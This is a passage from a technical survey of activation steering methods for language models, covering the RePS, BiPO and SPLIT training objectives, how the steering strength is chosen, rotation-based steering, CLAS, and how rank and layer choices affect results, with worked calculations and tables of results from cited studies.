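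Without the reference terms, the loss depends on how probable the two answers are under the steered model. The simplest such loss would use the difference between their log-probabilities. But an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a 200-token answer tends to have a total about twice as negative as a 100-token one, whatever its quality. RePS therefore divides each total by the number of tokens, a step it takes from *SimPO* (2024), which proposed a reference-free objective for ordinary fine-tuning. In *SimPO*'s experiments, removing the division made the model learn poorly from pairs whose better answer was the shorter one, and made it write longer texts.

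Steering vectors can also make responses longer when the training loss isn't divided by length. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) trained a vector on tutoring dialogues with such a loss, inspired by BiPO. At full strength, the vector made the tutor's turns longer because long examples contributed larger differences to the loss. The researchers needed a separate factor to reduce the vector's strength.

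For the half-trained vector from the BiPO example, dividing by length gives averages of −2.05 per token for the concept answer and −0.75 for the plain one. The difference is −1.3, and −log σ(−1.3) is 1.54. BiPO's loss was almost zero at this point, but this loss is still large enough for training to continue.

RePS then gives more weight to concept answers that the original model finds improbable. With *n*ᶜ and *n* for the lengths of the two answers, the quantity inside σ is

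Δ⁺ = (β⁺/*n*ᶜ) log *p*′(*y*ᶜ | *x*) − (1/*n*) log *p*′(*y* | *x*),

with the weight

β⁺ = max(log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y*ᶜ | *x*), 1).

In the example, β⁺ = max(−60 + 240, 1) = 180. If the original model already preferred the concept answer, the difference would be negative and the weight would be 1. RePS therefore still uses the original model as a reference to set the weight of each pair, but the original model no longer limits how far the steered model can move.

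With a weight of 180, Δ⁺ before training is 180 × (−2.4) + 0.6 = −431.4. Raising the concept answer's average log-probability by 0.1 adds 18 to Δ⁺, while lowering the plain answer's average by 0.1 adds 0.1. The plain answer therefore has almost no influence on this part of the loss, which is close to language modelling with extra weight on the least probable examples. This follows from the formula as printed, which computes β⁺ from whole-answer totals and everything else from per-token averages. If the code also uses averages for β⁺, the weight in the example is 1.8 and the two answers have similar influence.

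The other half of the loss trains the opposite use of the vector. BiPO subtracts the vector for this, but RePS removes from each activation whatever lies along the vector's direction. (For LoRA and ReFT, which have no single direction, it uses negative steering factors.) Write *p*⁰ for probabilities under this removal. The plain answer is now the preferred one:

Δ⁻ = (β⁻/*n*) log *p*⁰(*y* | *x*) − (1/*n*ᶜ) log *p*⁰(*y*ᶜ | *x*),

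where β⁻ = max(log *p*(*y*ᶜ | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*), 1). This weight is nearly always 1, because the original model already prefers the plain answer. The full loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻).

If the removal leaves the probabilities in the example unchanged, Δ⁻ is −0.6 + 2.4 = 1.8 and its part of the loss is only 0.15. Most of the loss at the start of training therefore comes from Δ⁺. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried leaving out the negative half but kept it after comparing scores. They also tried adding pairs made specifically for negative steering, but this did not help.

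Training one concept with RePS takes five to eight minutes on the graphics processors used in the RePS paper. The paper also reports that leaving out the end-of-answer token during training raised scores, but suggests this may be only because the judge prefers longer answers.

### The objectives compared

Wu, Yu and colleagues used each of the three objectives to train a steering vector at one layer. The scores below are averages over all the concepts tested.

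| Model and layer | BiPO | Language modelling | RePS | Gain of RePS over language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.093 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 0.104 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | not run | 1.219 | 1.230 | 0.011 |
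| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | not run | 1.228 | 1.269 | 0.041 |

RePS scores highest in every row. It outperforms language modelling by 7 to 14% on Gemma-2 and by 1 to 3% on the larger Gemma-3 models. RePS also scores highest throughout when LoRA replaces the steering vector, but sometimes does not with LoReFT.

The comparison was fair in most respects. Every combination of objective and form got the same tuning budget, 72 trial runs on Gemma-2 and 168 on Gemma-3, over the same grid of learning rates, batch sizes, dropout rates and numbers of passes through the data. However, tuning led to longer training for RePS. For a vector on the 2B model, the best settings were 6 passes in batches of 12 (36 updates) for language modelling and 18 passes in batches of 6 (216 updates) for RePS.

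The choice of concepts for the tuning runs may have slightly biased the comparison. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained vectors for ten random concepts with RePS, then tuned on only the three whose scores best tracked the average. These three concepts therefore represent RePS's behaviour well, but they may represent that of the other objectives less well.

Each final experiment also used only one random seed. In a separate check, three repeats of the same run gave maximum scores that differed by up to 0.05, which is more than either gain on Gemma-3. Averaging over 100 concepts makes the final scores steadier than those from a single tuning run, but a lead of 0.011 is still too small to count as a difference.

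It is unclear whether the gain shrinks with model size. The Gemma-3 experiments also had better training data, longer answers and more than twice as many tuning runs, and Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest the extra tuning improved every method. Bao and colleagues found a larger gain on a larger model. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, language modelling scored 0.798 and RePS 0.947 across 100 concepts.

That gain depended partly on how the steering factor was set. When the factor was trained together with the vector, the scores on Qwen became 0.919 for language modelling and 0.982 for the preference objective, RePS. The gap narrowed on Gemma-2 too, from 0.093 to 0.033 on the 2B model and from 0.104 to 0.065 on the 9B model. Some of RePS's advantage may therefore come from getting the steering strength right, which language modelling can also do when the factor is trained.

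The preference objective also reduces the model's accuracy on general questions more than language modelling does, an effect the steering score does not measure. On a shortened version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Bao and colleagues measured 74.0% for Gemma-2-9B without steering. Vectors acting on every token reduced this to 54.2% when trained with language modelling and to 41.3% when trained with the preference objective. The preference objective also gave lower scores than language modelling on the other two models, but by a smaller margin.

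The table overstates how much of BiPO's deficit comes from its loss. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained BiPO with a fixed steering factor of 1, but sampled the factor for the other two objectives. Language modelling with a fixed factor of 1 had scored only 0.072 and 0.024 in AxBench, at the layers where BiPO later scored 0.199 and 0.217. The two experiments differ in their tuning and other settings, so this comparison does not show that BiPO is the better objective.

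Xu, Wu and colleagues separately tested a BiPO-style objective on Gemma-2-9B. On a personality classification task, their vector reached 99% accuracy, compared with 50% for the unsteered model. On open-ended questions about power-seeking, it scored 1.93 out of 4, barely above the unsteered model's 1.87, while a RePS vector scored 3.61. On AxBench concepts, the BiPO-style vector scored 0.631 and RePS scored 1.555. Power-seeking was one of the traits BiPO was built for, so the low score there suggests that BiPO doesn't fail only on odd concepts such as bridges in programming answers. The result fits better with the arithmetic above, because the gap between log-probabilities can be very large in a long answer, and BiPO's loss can fall almost to zero long before the vector closes that gap.

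### How vectors break down when pushed too hard

A steering vector can also fail by being too strong, and the resulting text differs by training objective. Wu, Yu and colleagues asked a model which herbs can be dried at home while steering it with a vector for "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". They used a steering factor of 40, twice the largest factor they used in training on Gemma-2.

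The RePS vector produced broken but recognisable phrases, such as "a joyous gathering that brings delight" and "how the joyful moments around". The language-modelling vector produced mostly commas and short common words, with "joyful" and "delightful" scattered among them and repetitions such as "that is is". Neither text mentions a herb. Wu, Yu and colleagues saw the same contrast for all their concepts and concluded that RePS vectors encode directions for whole sequences of text, while language-modelling vectors act more on single words.

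The example shows a clear contrast, but the explanation for it is less certain. A factor of 40 steers equally strongly with both vectors only if they have the same length, and training did not fix their lengths. At the same factor, a longer vector would be further past the point where the model's output breaks down. The judge's fluency ratings also fell similarly for both objectives as the factor rose. RePS changes the kind of nonsense a model writes when steered too strongly, but it does not clearly raise the factor at which the nonsense begins.

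### SPLIT's separate term for usable text

Xu, Wu and colleagues designed an objective, SPLIT, that tries to prevent such breakdowns during training. They distinguish preference, which is the model's inclination towards the concept, from utility, which is its ability to write a coherent answer to the request. To measure both, they assume that the probability of each answer is a product of the two:

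*p*′(*y*ᶜ | *x*) = *U* × *C* and *p*′(*y* | *x*) = *U* × (1 − *C*).

Here *U* is utility and *C* is preference for the concept. Adding the two equations gives *U*, and dividing one by the other gives the odds *C*/(1 − *C*). If a model gives a short concept answer a probability of 0.02 and a plain one 0.18, then *U* = 0.20 and *C* = 0.10. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.06 and 0.02, *C* rises to 0.75 but *U* falls to 0.08. The concept answer is now more likely than the plain one, but only because the plain answer has lost most of its probability to texts outside the pair.

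This definition of utility is narrow because *U* counts only two of the many good answers to a request. A vector that moved probability from these two to other sensible answers would appear to damage the model.

SPLIT lowers two losses at once. Let *L*ᶜ = −log *p*′(*y*ᶜ | *x*) and *L* = −log *p*′(*y* | *x*) be the language-modelling losses of the two answers. The utility loss is

λ₁*L*ᶜ + λ₂*L*,

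which keeps both answers probable. The margin loss is

γ max(0, θ − (*L* − *L*ᶜ)),

where *L* − *L*ᶜ is the logarithm of the odds *C*/(1 − *C*). This loss is positive until the concept answer leads the plain one by the margin θ, and zero from then on. The constants λ₁, λ₂ and γ set the weights.

Adding the two losses shows how training proceeds. Before the concept answer reaches the margin, the total is

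(λ₁ + γ)*L*ᶜ + (λ₂ − γ)*L* + γθ.

Training with SPLIT always makes the concept answer more probable. Before the margin is reached, it makes the plain answer less probable only if γ is larger than λ₂. If the two are equal, the plain answer drops out of the loss and SPLIT becomes ordinary language modelling on the concept answer. Past the margin, only the utility loss remains, so training makes both answers more probable. The positive half of RePS always pushes the probability of the plain answer down, although the pressure fades once Δ⁺ is well above zero.

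Xu, Wu and colleagues compared SPLIT with language modelling and RePS on ten AxBench concepts, using layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B. They tested steering vectors, LoRA and direct training of one feed-forward matrix. The table gives steering scores.

| Model and form | Language modelling | RePS | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, steering vector | 1.449 | 1.555 | 1.648 |
| Gemma-2-9B, LoRA | 1.519 | 1.653 | 1.641 |
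| Gemma-2-9B, one full matrix | 1.454 | 1.636 | 1.623 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, steering vector | 1.580 | 1.641 | 1.650 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 1.318 | 1.401 | 1.636 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one full matrix | 1.129 | 1.416 | 1.433 |

These scores are much higher than those in the earlier comparison, but the two sets are not directly comparable because the judge was a different model, gpt-4.1-mini, and the test instructions came from the same collection as the training instructions. Even without steering, Gemma scored 0.495.

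SPLIT and RePS both beat language modelling everywhere, which supports the earlier finding that pairs help. SPLIT has the highest concept score in all six rows, but on Gemma its steering score is slightly below RePS's for LoRA and for the full matrix. Because SPLIT was designed to protect utility, its advantage might have been expected in fluency and relevance instead of concept score.

The test set was also small, with eight instructions for each of the ten concepts. Each of the 80 answers could score up to 2 points, for a maximum total of 160. SPLIT lost twice on Gemma, by about 1 point each time, and won by similarly small margins with the Qwen vector and the Qwen matrix. Its lead was sizeable only for the Gemma vector, at about 7 points, and the Qwen LoRA, at about 19.

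## How strongly to apply the intervention

A steering vector that points in a good direction still fails if it is too weak to change the answer or so strong that it makes the answer incoherent. The strength needed depends on the size of the activations, which differs between layers, models and tokens.

### Strength relative to the activation

An activation's norm is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If an activation has a norm of 100, adding a perpendicular steering vector of length 1 turns it by about 0.6 degrees, and adding one of length 100 turns it by 45 degrees. This angle matters more than the length of the added vector because Llama, Qwen and Gemma models normalise the activation before the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer use it.

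Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, worked out how large a push has to be. They measure alignment by the cosine of the angle between an activation and the steering vector, which is 1 when both point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. To raise the cosine from *c* to *t* with a vector of length 1, the steering factor has to be

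α = ‖*h*‖ × (*t*√(1 − *c*²)/√(1 − *t*²) − *c*),

where ‖*h*‖ is the norm of the activation. Starting from a cosine of 0, a target of 0.5 takes a push 0.58 times as long as the activation, and a target of 0.7 takes one 0.98 times as long.

Activation norms tend to grow with depth because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a factor that works at an early layer may be too weak at a later one. Norms also differ between models. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained steering vectors with factors of 2 to 20 on Gemma-2 and 20 to 200 on Gemma-3. The trained vectors had norms of about 20 to 30, and the factors were chosen to bring the scaled vectors roughly to the typical activation norm. On Gemma-2, the scaled vectors therefore had norms of about 40 to 600. For LoRA and LoReFT, they used factors of 0.2 to 2. Both methods multiply their input by trained matrices, so the size of the edit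 can grow with the size of the input.

Even within one layer, adding a fixed vector rotates some tokens' activations more than others. In Llama and Qwen models, the activation of a prompt's first token can have a far larger norm than the rest, so the vector barely rotates it. Norms vary less among the tokens a model generates. At the layers Aparin and Gaintseva steered, the standard deviation of these norms was 11 to 16% of the mean in five instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, and 21% in Gemma-2-9B.

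### Why AxBench's trained vectors failed

Steering vectors trained with language modelling scored 0.072 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B in AxBench and 0.663 in the later experiments by Wu, Yu and colleagues. Both used the same objective, example answers and form of intervention, and the main change was in its strength. In AxBench, Wu, Arora and colleagues kept the vector at length 1 and added it without a scaling factor during training, so it could hardly change the direction of the activations.

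The vector was multiplied by larger factors at test time, so a weak intervention during the test is probably not the explanation. Training more likely found a poor direction. When the vector added during training is tiny, training can only find the direction that helps most at that size. The later layers are not linear, so that direction may be a bad one for a vector hundreds of times as long. ReFT-r1 fits this explanation, since its detection scores strengthen the intervention during training and it scored 0.633 at the same layer.

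Wu, Yu and colleagues let the vector take any norm and drew a random steering factor at each training step. They also retuned the other training settings and added one trained constant to every number in the activation. No experiment changed only the norm, so the gain of 0.591 is the combined effect of all these changes.

### Sampling the factor during training

For Gemma-2, the random factor is one of the ten even numbers from 2 to 20. The model runs on the training examples with that multiple of the vector added, and gradient descent adjusts the vector as usual. Over many steps, the vector has to lower the loss at all ten strengths.

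This helps partly because the optimiser limits how far the vector can grow during training. Wu, Yu and colleagues used AdamW, which moves each trained number by roughly the learning rate at every update, however large the gradient is. Their best settings for language modelling on the 2B model were 36 updates with a learning rate that falls steadily from 0.04 to zero, so each number can move by only about 0.04 × 36 / 2 = 0.72 in total. A vector of 2,304 numbers that starts near zero can therefore reach a norm of about 0.72 × √2,304 ≈ 35, which is in line with the reported norms of 20 to 30. The longest push this run could learn is about 35 with a factor of 1 and about 700 with a factor of 20.

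Without a suitable factor, the strength a vector reaches depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of updates. Some settings leave the vector too weak to be useful and others make it too strong. Wu, Yu and colleagues compared tuning runs with and without sampled factors and found that scores varied much more without them. Most of this variation was between settings, so sampling factors makes tuning easier.

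The comparison does not show whether the randomness matters, since a well-chosen fixed factor might work as well. Training at several strengths could also help at test time, because AxBench picks the factor based on only five answers per concept. If that choice is slightly wrong, a vector that works across a range of strengths has a smaller drop in performance. The range still has to be chosen, and Wu, Yu and colleagues found that it affected performance.

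### Preference and utility as the factor grows

The steering score shows how good an answer is at one strength, but it doesn't show how the model's probabilities change on the way there. Xu, Wu and colleagues tracked preference *C* and utility *U*, the two quantities behind SPLIT, as they varied the factor. They converted both to log-odds:

preference log-odds = log(*C*/(1 − *C*)), utility log-odds = log(*U*/(1 − *U*)).

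Log-odds are zero at a probability of 50% and have no upper or lower limit. The odds *C*/(1 − *C*) are the ratio of the concept answer's probability to the plain answer's, and *U* is the sum of the two probabilities. In the example used for SPLIT, steering raised the concept answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.06 and lowered the plain answer's from 0.18 to 0.02. The preference log-odds therefore rose from log(0.02/0.18) = −2.2 to log(0.06/0.02) = 1.1, while the utility log-odds fell from log(0.20/0.80) = −1.4 to log(0.08/0.92) = −2.4.

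Whole answers have tiny probabilities, so Xu, Wu and colleagues sometimes use the average loss per token instead of the total. The results are no longer true probabilities. If the average log-probabilities were −0.6 and −0.7, exponentiating them would give 0.55 and 0.50. These add up to more than 1, so the utility log-odds would be the logarithm of a negative number.

Xu, Wu and colleagues measured these curves for steering vectors, LoRA and direct changes to one weight matrix, in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were a psychopathy questionnaire, questions about power-seeking, and ten AxBench concepts. All the interventions gave curves of similar shape. Preference rises in proportion to the factor near zero, changes slope in a transitional region, and flattens out at large factors. Utility is highest near zero and falls in both directions before it levels off. In some cases, slight steering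 raised utility above the unsteered model's.

To describe the curves, Xu, Wu and colleagues assume that steering gradually makes activations unreadable for the later layers. The share of "validity" that remains at factor *m* is

*D*(*m*) = [1 + (*m* − *m*₀)²/*L*]⁻ᵖ.

*D* equals 1 at *m*₀ and shrinks on both sides of it. *L* sets how far the factor can go before validity drops much, and *p* sets how steeply it drops after that. Positive and negative factors have separate values of *m*₀, *L* and *p*, because a model may be easier to steer one way than the other. The two curves are then

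preference log-odds = (*sm* + *k*₁)*D*(*m*) + *k*₂,

utility log-odds = *k*₃*D*(*m*) + *k*₄.

The slope *s* is large when the intervention points along the model's own direction for the concept. The expression for utility has no such term because Xu, Wu and colleagues assume that a concept direction is roughly perpendicular to whatever direction represents utility.

The following table uses the invented constants *m*₀ = 0, *L* = 100, *p* = 1, *s* = 0.5, *k*₁ = −2, *k*₂ = 0, *k*₃ = 4 and *k*₄ = −5.

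| Steering factor *m* | *D*(*m*) | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.4 | −1.8 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.5 | −3.0 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1.6 | −4.2 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 1.1 | −4.8 |

Increasing the steering strength from 0 to 5 raises preference by 2.4 and lowers utility by 0.8. Going from 10 to 20 raises preference by only 0.1 and lowers utility by 1.2. At 40, preference is lower than at 10. Xu, Wu and colleagues designed SPLIT in response to this trade-off.

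### What the fits show about an activation manifold

The formulas fit the measured curves closely for vectors, LoRA and weight changes. Xu, Wu and colleagues report *R*², the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. *R*² was at least 0.95 for 36 of the 42 preference curves, with a low of 0.83, and at least 0.96 for all the utility curves.

*D* is based on the activation manifold hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, activations from ordinary text lie in or near a thin, possibly curved region of activation space, called a manifold, and the later layers work reliably only on activations in or near it. Adding a multiple of a vector moves an activation along a straight line, which eventually leaves this region. If the hypothesis is right, *m*₀ is the factor at which the line meets the manifold again.

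A high *R*² is weak evidence for this account because the preference formula has nine adjustable constants, counting both sides of zero, and can fit many smooth curves that rise, bend and flatten. Xu, Wu and colleagues inferred *m*₀ and *L* from the model's output probabilities. They did not measure how far steered activations were from ordinary ones.

Normalisation could make both curves level off even without a manifold. As the factor *m* grows, *mv* makes up more and more of *h* + *mv*, until the normalised sum points almost exactly along *v*, whatever *h* was. The later layers then receive nearly the same input for every text, so raising *m* further changes little.

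For steering vectors, a curve fitted to the training examples mostly predicted the test examples too, with an *R*² of 0.65 to 0.80 for preference on the AxBench concepts. The same figure ranged from −0.56 to 0.74 for LoRA and from −12.03 to −1.16 for weight changes. A negative *R*² means the curve predicted worse than a flat line at the average. The curve's general shape therefore recurs, but constants fitted to the training examples often do not fit the test examples when the size of the edit depends on the input.

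### Rotating the activation

Adding a vector changes both the direction of an activation and its norm. If unusual norms cause the damage to the output, rotating the activation should be safer. *Selective Steering* (2026) describes one such method, Angular Steering, which Vu and Nguyen introduced in 2025. It rotates the part of the activation that lies in a chosen plane to a chosen angle. The angle replaces the steering factor, and the norm stays the same.

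Suppose the part of the vector in the plane is (0, 10), where the first number measures the concept. Rotating it 30 degrees towards the concept gives (5, 8.7), while adding 5 to the first number gives (5, 10). Both raise the concept by 5, but rotation shrinks the second number, while addition leaves it unchanged and so makes the whole vector longer. At 5 degrees, rotation gives (0.87, 9.96) and the matching addition gives (0.87, 10), which are almost the same. *ORBIT* (2026) therefore treats addition as approximately equal to rotation by a small angle.

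Aparin and Gaintseva tested the two assumptions behind rotation: that concepts lie in the direction of an activation, and that its norm should stay fixed. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Each steering vector was a difference in means, applied at a layer three quarters of the way through the model.

The first assumption held. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, linear probes classified the sentiment of film reviews with 92.5% accuracy when trained on the full activations, 92.4% when trained on activations rescaled to length 1, and 53.4% when trained on the norm alone. Guessing gives about 50%. Discarding the norm barely reduced accuracy, even in Gemma, where norms vary most.

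The second assumption failed under strong steering. Aparin and Gaintseva compared rotation with a version of addition that scales the steering vector separately for each token, so that both methods give every token the same cosine with the steering vector. The resulting activations differ only in norm. At high cosines, rotation lowered accuracy on general questions and raised perplexity on ordinary text much more than addition did. Higher perplexity means the model predicts the text less well.

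They then rotated activations to a cosine of 0.7 with the vector and multiplied the result by a constant. Increasing the norm by 20%, the most they tried, cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, so the best increase could be larger. Steering success changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across all the norms tested. Simply adding the vector to an activation perpendicular to it until the cosine reaches 0.7 increases the norm by 40%.

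The reason a longer activation helps is uncertain. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm limits how much information an activation can carry, so when the norm is fixed, a strong concept leaves less room for other information. Another possibility is that later layers normalise the activation they read but add their updates to the unnormalised stream, so a longer activation gives those updates less weight. This could help if steering distorts the updates.

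When they used a single factor for all tokens, restoring each activation's original norm after the addition made little difference, which suggests that the norm doesn't play a large role. A method that rotated every token's activation by the same angle also preserved the norm but raised perplexity far more, so how the rotation varies from token to token matters too.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the manifold hypothesis than the curve fits do. They kept the activation's norm and its cosine with the concept fixed, and rotated only the component orthogonal to the concept. Perplexity rose in almost every case, least for random directions and most for directions in which activations normally vary most. Disturbing other information can therefore do damage even when the concept and the norm are exactly as intended.

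These experiments used extracted vectors and familiar traits such as positive sentiment. They did not test whether trained vectors for unusual AxBench concepts behave the same way.

### Strength that depends on the context

A fixed factor also ignores what the model is writing. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, introduced a method, CLAS, that computes a new strength for every token at every layer:

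*h* + (*c*·*h* + *b*)*d*.

The direction *d* has length 1 and comes from a probe trained to distinguish prompts with the concept from prompts without it. CLAS keeps *d* fixed and trains only the sensing vector *c* and the constant *b*. This makes it a rank-1 DiReFT with a fixed output direction. If *c* were zero, CLAS would add the same vector for every input.

Hsu and colleagues extracted *d* from 50 to 200 labelled prompts, then trained *c* and *b* with language modelling on ten example answers per task. They tested 11 tasks, including positive sentiment, ornate vocabulary, step-by-step arithmetic and translation. The test prompts did not mention the desired behaviour. The main baseline added the same directions with one factor for all layers, chosen by trying many values. Another baseline used a separate fixed factor for each layer, trained with the same objective as CLAS. The table gives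 average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | One factor, chosen by search | One trained factor per layer | CLAS | CLAS with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1 | 54.3 | 86.5 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4 | 50.8 | 88.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 54.0 | 83.6 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3 | 36.1 | 58.9 | 46.5 |

CLAS gained 8 to 21 percentage points over the single factor. The trained factors per layer did worse than the search, so the gain must come from letting the strength vary with the activation, not from the training objective or from separate strengths for each layer. Tuning CLAS on Qwen took 168 seconds per task, compared with 3,623 for the search, which has to generate and grade answers at every strength.

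Sentiment gained only 1.5 points, averaged over the four models, and ornate vocabulary lost 4.75. Arithmetic gained 34 points and translation 22. A constant intervention seems to be enough for a style that should be present in every sentence, but not for behaviour that requires different actions at different points in the answer.

In a separate experiment, the model had to return three fields: a negative version of a text, a positive version and an exact copy. Using one direction per layer, CLAS pushed the first two fields opposite ways along it and left the copy almost untouched. A fixed factor could not do this, because its sign stays the same throughout the answer.

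CLAS seems to do more than adjust the strength of a meaningful direction, because it also improves results with random directions. These averaged 23 to 36% with fixed factors but reached 47 to 72% with CLAS, and on six of the 11 tasks they were then competitive with the extracted directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, CLAS trains 4,097 parameters at each of 32 layers, about 131,000 in total. That is evidently enough for the sensing vectors to learn much of a task even when CLAS can change activations only along arbitrary directions.

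Hsu and colleagues also compared CLAS with rank-1 LoRA and DiReFT trained on the same ten answers. CLAS had the highest average accuracy on the three larger models, although it led LoRA by only 0.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B. DiReFT was best on the smallest model. CLAS had an advantage because it also used the labelled prompts, which the other two methods did not. With 100 example answers, CLAS barely led on Qwen, and both LoRA and DiReFT did better than it on Llama-3.1-8B.

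Wu, Yu and colleagues had tried a similar idea on steering vectors. They added a trained layer that computed a steering factor from each activation. Another version used a gate that picked the factor from a short list. Neither raised scores significantly. Schedules that changed the strength during an answer, or stopped steering after a set number of tokens, also had negligible effects.

The most likely reason is the difference in tasks. AxBench tests for one concept throughout an answer, which makes it more like the sentiment and vocabulary tasks, where CLAS gained almost nothing. The direction matters too, because Wu, Yu and colleagues trained theirs for the task, while CLAS uses an extracted one, which leaves more for a variable strength to correct. CLAS also acts at every layer, while their steering vectors act at only one. Running CLAS on AxBench concepts, and adding a gate to a trained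 vector on the arithmetic and translation tasks, would help separate these explanations.

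## Choosing the rank, the layers and the token positions

Besides the strength, a developer has to choose an intervention's rank (the number of directions it can write to), the layers it edits and the tokens it acts on. Published comparisons often change all three at once. For example, Wu, Yu and colleagues compared a rank-1 steering vector that acts on every token at one layer with a rank-4 LoReFT that acts on ten prompt tokens at four layers. If one scores higher, the cause could be the rank, the layers, the tokens or a combination of these.

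### Rank

The table gives steering scores for the three forms, all trained with RePS. On Gemma-2, each layer has its own list of concepts.

| Model and concepts | Steering vector, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 4 | LoReFT, rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer-10 concepts | 0.756 | 0.798 | 0.758 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer-20 concepts | 0.606 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer-20 concepts | 0.892 | 0.631 | 0.757 |
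| Gemma-2-9B, layer-31 concepts | 0.624 | 0.633 | 0.759 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.230 | 0.950 | 0.651 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.269 | 0.982 | 0.436 |

The rank-4 forms score highest on the 2B model, but the vector scores highest by a wide margin on both Gemma-3 models. The extra directions alone cannot explain this reversal, because a rank-4 adapter can leave three of its directions unused and so do anything the rank-1 version of the same adapter can. If it scores lower, the cause must be how it was trained or where it acts.

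On Gemma-3, Wu, Yu and colleagues searched for the best layer for the vector but chose the layers for LoRA and LoReFT in advance, using layers 20, 24, 28 and 32 in the 27B model. LoRA and LoReFT were also harder to tune. For the vector, the researchers tried 24 combinations of other settings at each of seven layers, 168 in all. The grid printed for LoRA and LoReFT has only 24 combinations, with lower learning rates. For LoRA with RePS on the 27B model, the best learning rate was 0.001, the lowest in that grid, so a lower one might have worked better.

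The LoReFT score on the 27B model is the least reliable number in the table. Wu, Yu and colleagues wrote that tuning LoReFT on this model would take an impractical number of runs, and they list no settings for it. LoReFT scored only 0.129 on this model when trained with the language modelling objective instead of RePS.

LoReFT also edited only ten prompt tokens, and the influence of those edits may fade over a long answer. Answers were limited to 128 tokens on Gemma-2 but 768 on Gemma-3. Fading cannot fully explain why LoReFT fell behind, because LoRA acts on every token and also fell behind.

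Hsu and colleagues came closer to testing rank alone. They trained LoRA and DiReFT, the simpler ReFT variant, at every layer and on every token, with ten example answers per task. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on ten of their 11 tasks, leaving out jailbreaking, on which both methods failed at rank 1.

| Model | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 4 | LoRA, rank 8 | DiReFT, rank 1 | DiReFT, rank 4 | DiReFT, rank 8 |
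|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 84.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77.9 | 81.6 | 76.3 | 84.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 76.4 | 83.3 | 73.7 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 62.4 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 65.1 | 55.6 | 56.8 |

Raising the rank did not consistently improve scores. Rank 4 was best for LoRA on three models but lowered the score by 6.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B, and DiReFT's score on the 70B model fell by about 20 points from rank 1 to rank 8. The learning rate also varied in this comparison, because ranks 4 and 8 did not train well at 0.003 and Hsu and colleagues lowered it to 0.001 for them.

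A higher rank did reduce the damage steering caused on other tasks, at least for one target. When Hsu and colleagues steered models towards refusing toxic requests, DiReFT lowered accuracy across all 11 tasks by an average of 27 points at rank 1 and 13 points at rank 8. For LoRA, the loss shrank from 20 points to 15. When they steered towards step-by-step arithmetic, rank made almost no difference to the damage.

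In the largest comparison, *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained LoRAs of rank 1, 4, 8, 16 and 64 on 17 question-answering and classification tasks with 18 models. They chose the learning rate separately for each model, task and rank. From rank 1 to rank 64, mean accuracy changed by 0.003 and no task gained more than 0.009, while the number of trained parameters on Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 1.2 million to 74 million.

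Rank 1 is less restrictive in that experiment than it sounds, because Gröger and colleagues attached a LoRA to all seven weight matrices in every layer, which makes 196 separate rank-1 adapters in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The result shows only that 196 directions are enough for these tasks. The tasks also have labelled answers, so they do not test whether a model can express a given concept in unrelated text, such as gambling in a paragraph about noble houses.

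In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave LoRA about ten times as many parameters as their own method because they said LoRA gets much worse at low ranks. Gröger and colleagues found no such decline, and their evidence is stronger because they tested low ranks on 306 pairs of model and task. The learning rate may be one reason for the disagreement, since a rate that suits rank 8 may not suit rank 1.

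Adila and colleagues' adapter, which adds a trained low-rank edit at every layer, gained from higher rank on some tasks. On ListOps, where the model must compute the result of long nested operations on lists of numbers, Qwen3-4B scored 74.0% with rank 8 and 63.6% with rank 1. On the other five tasks, rank 1 was slightly better on average. This suggests that extra directions help when a task needs a calculation the model does not already do well, but expressing a concept such as gambling does not require one.

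### Early and late layers

In AxBench, steering works better at an earlier layer. The RePS vector's score is 0.150 lower at layer 20 than at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and 0.268 lower at layer 31 than at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42.

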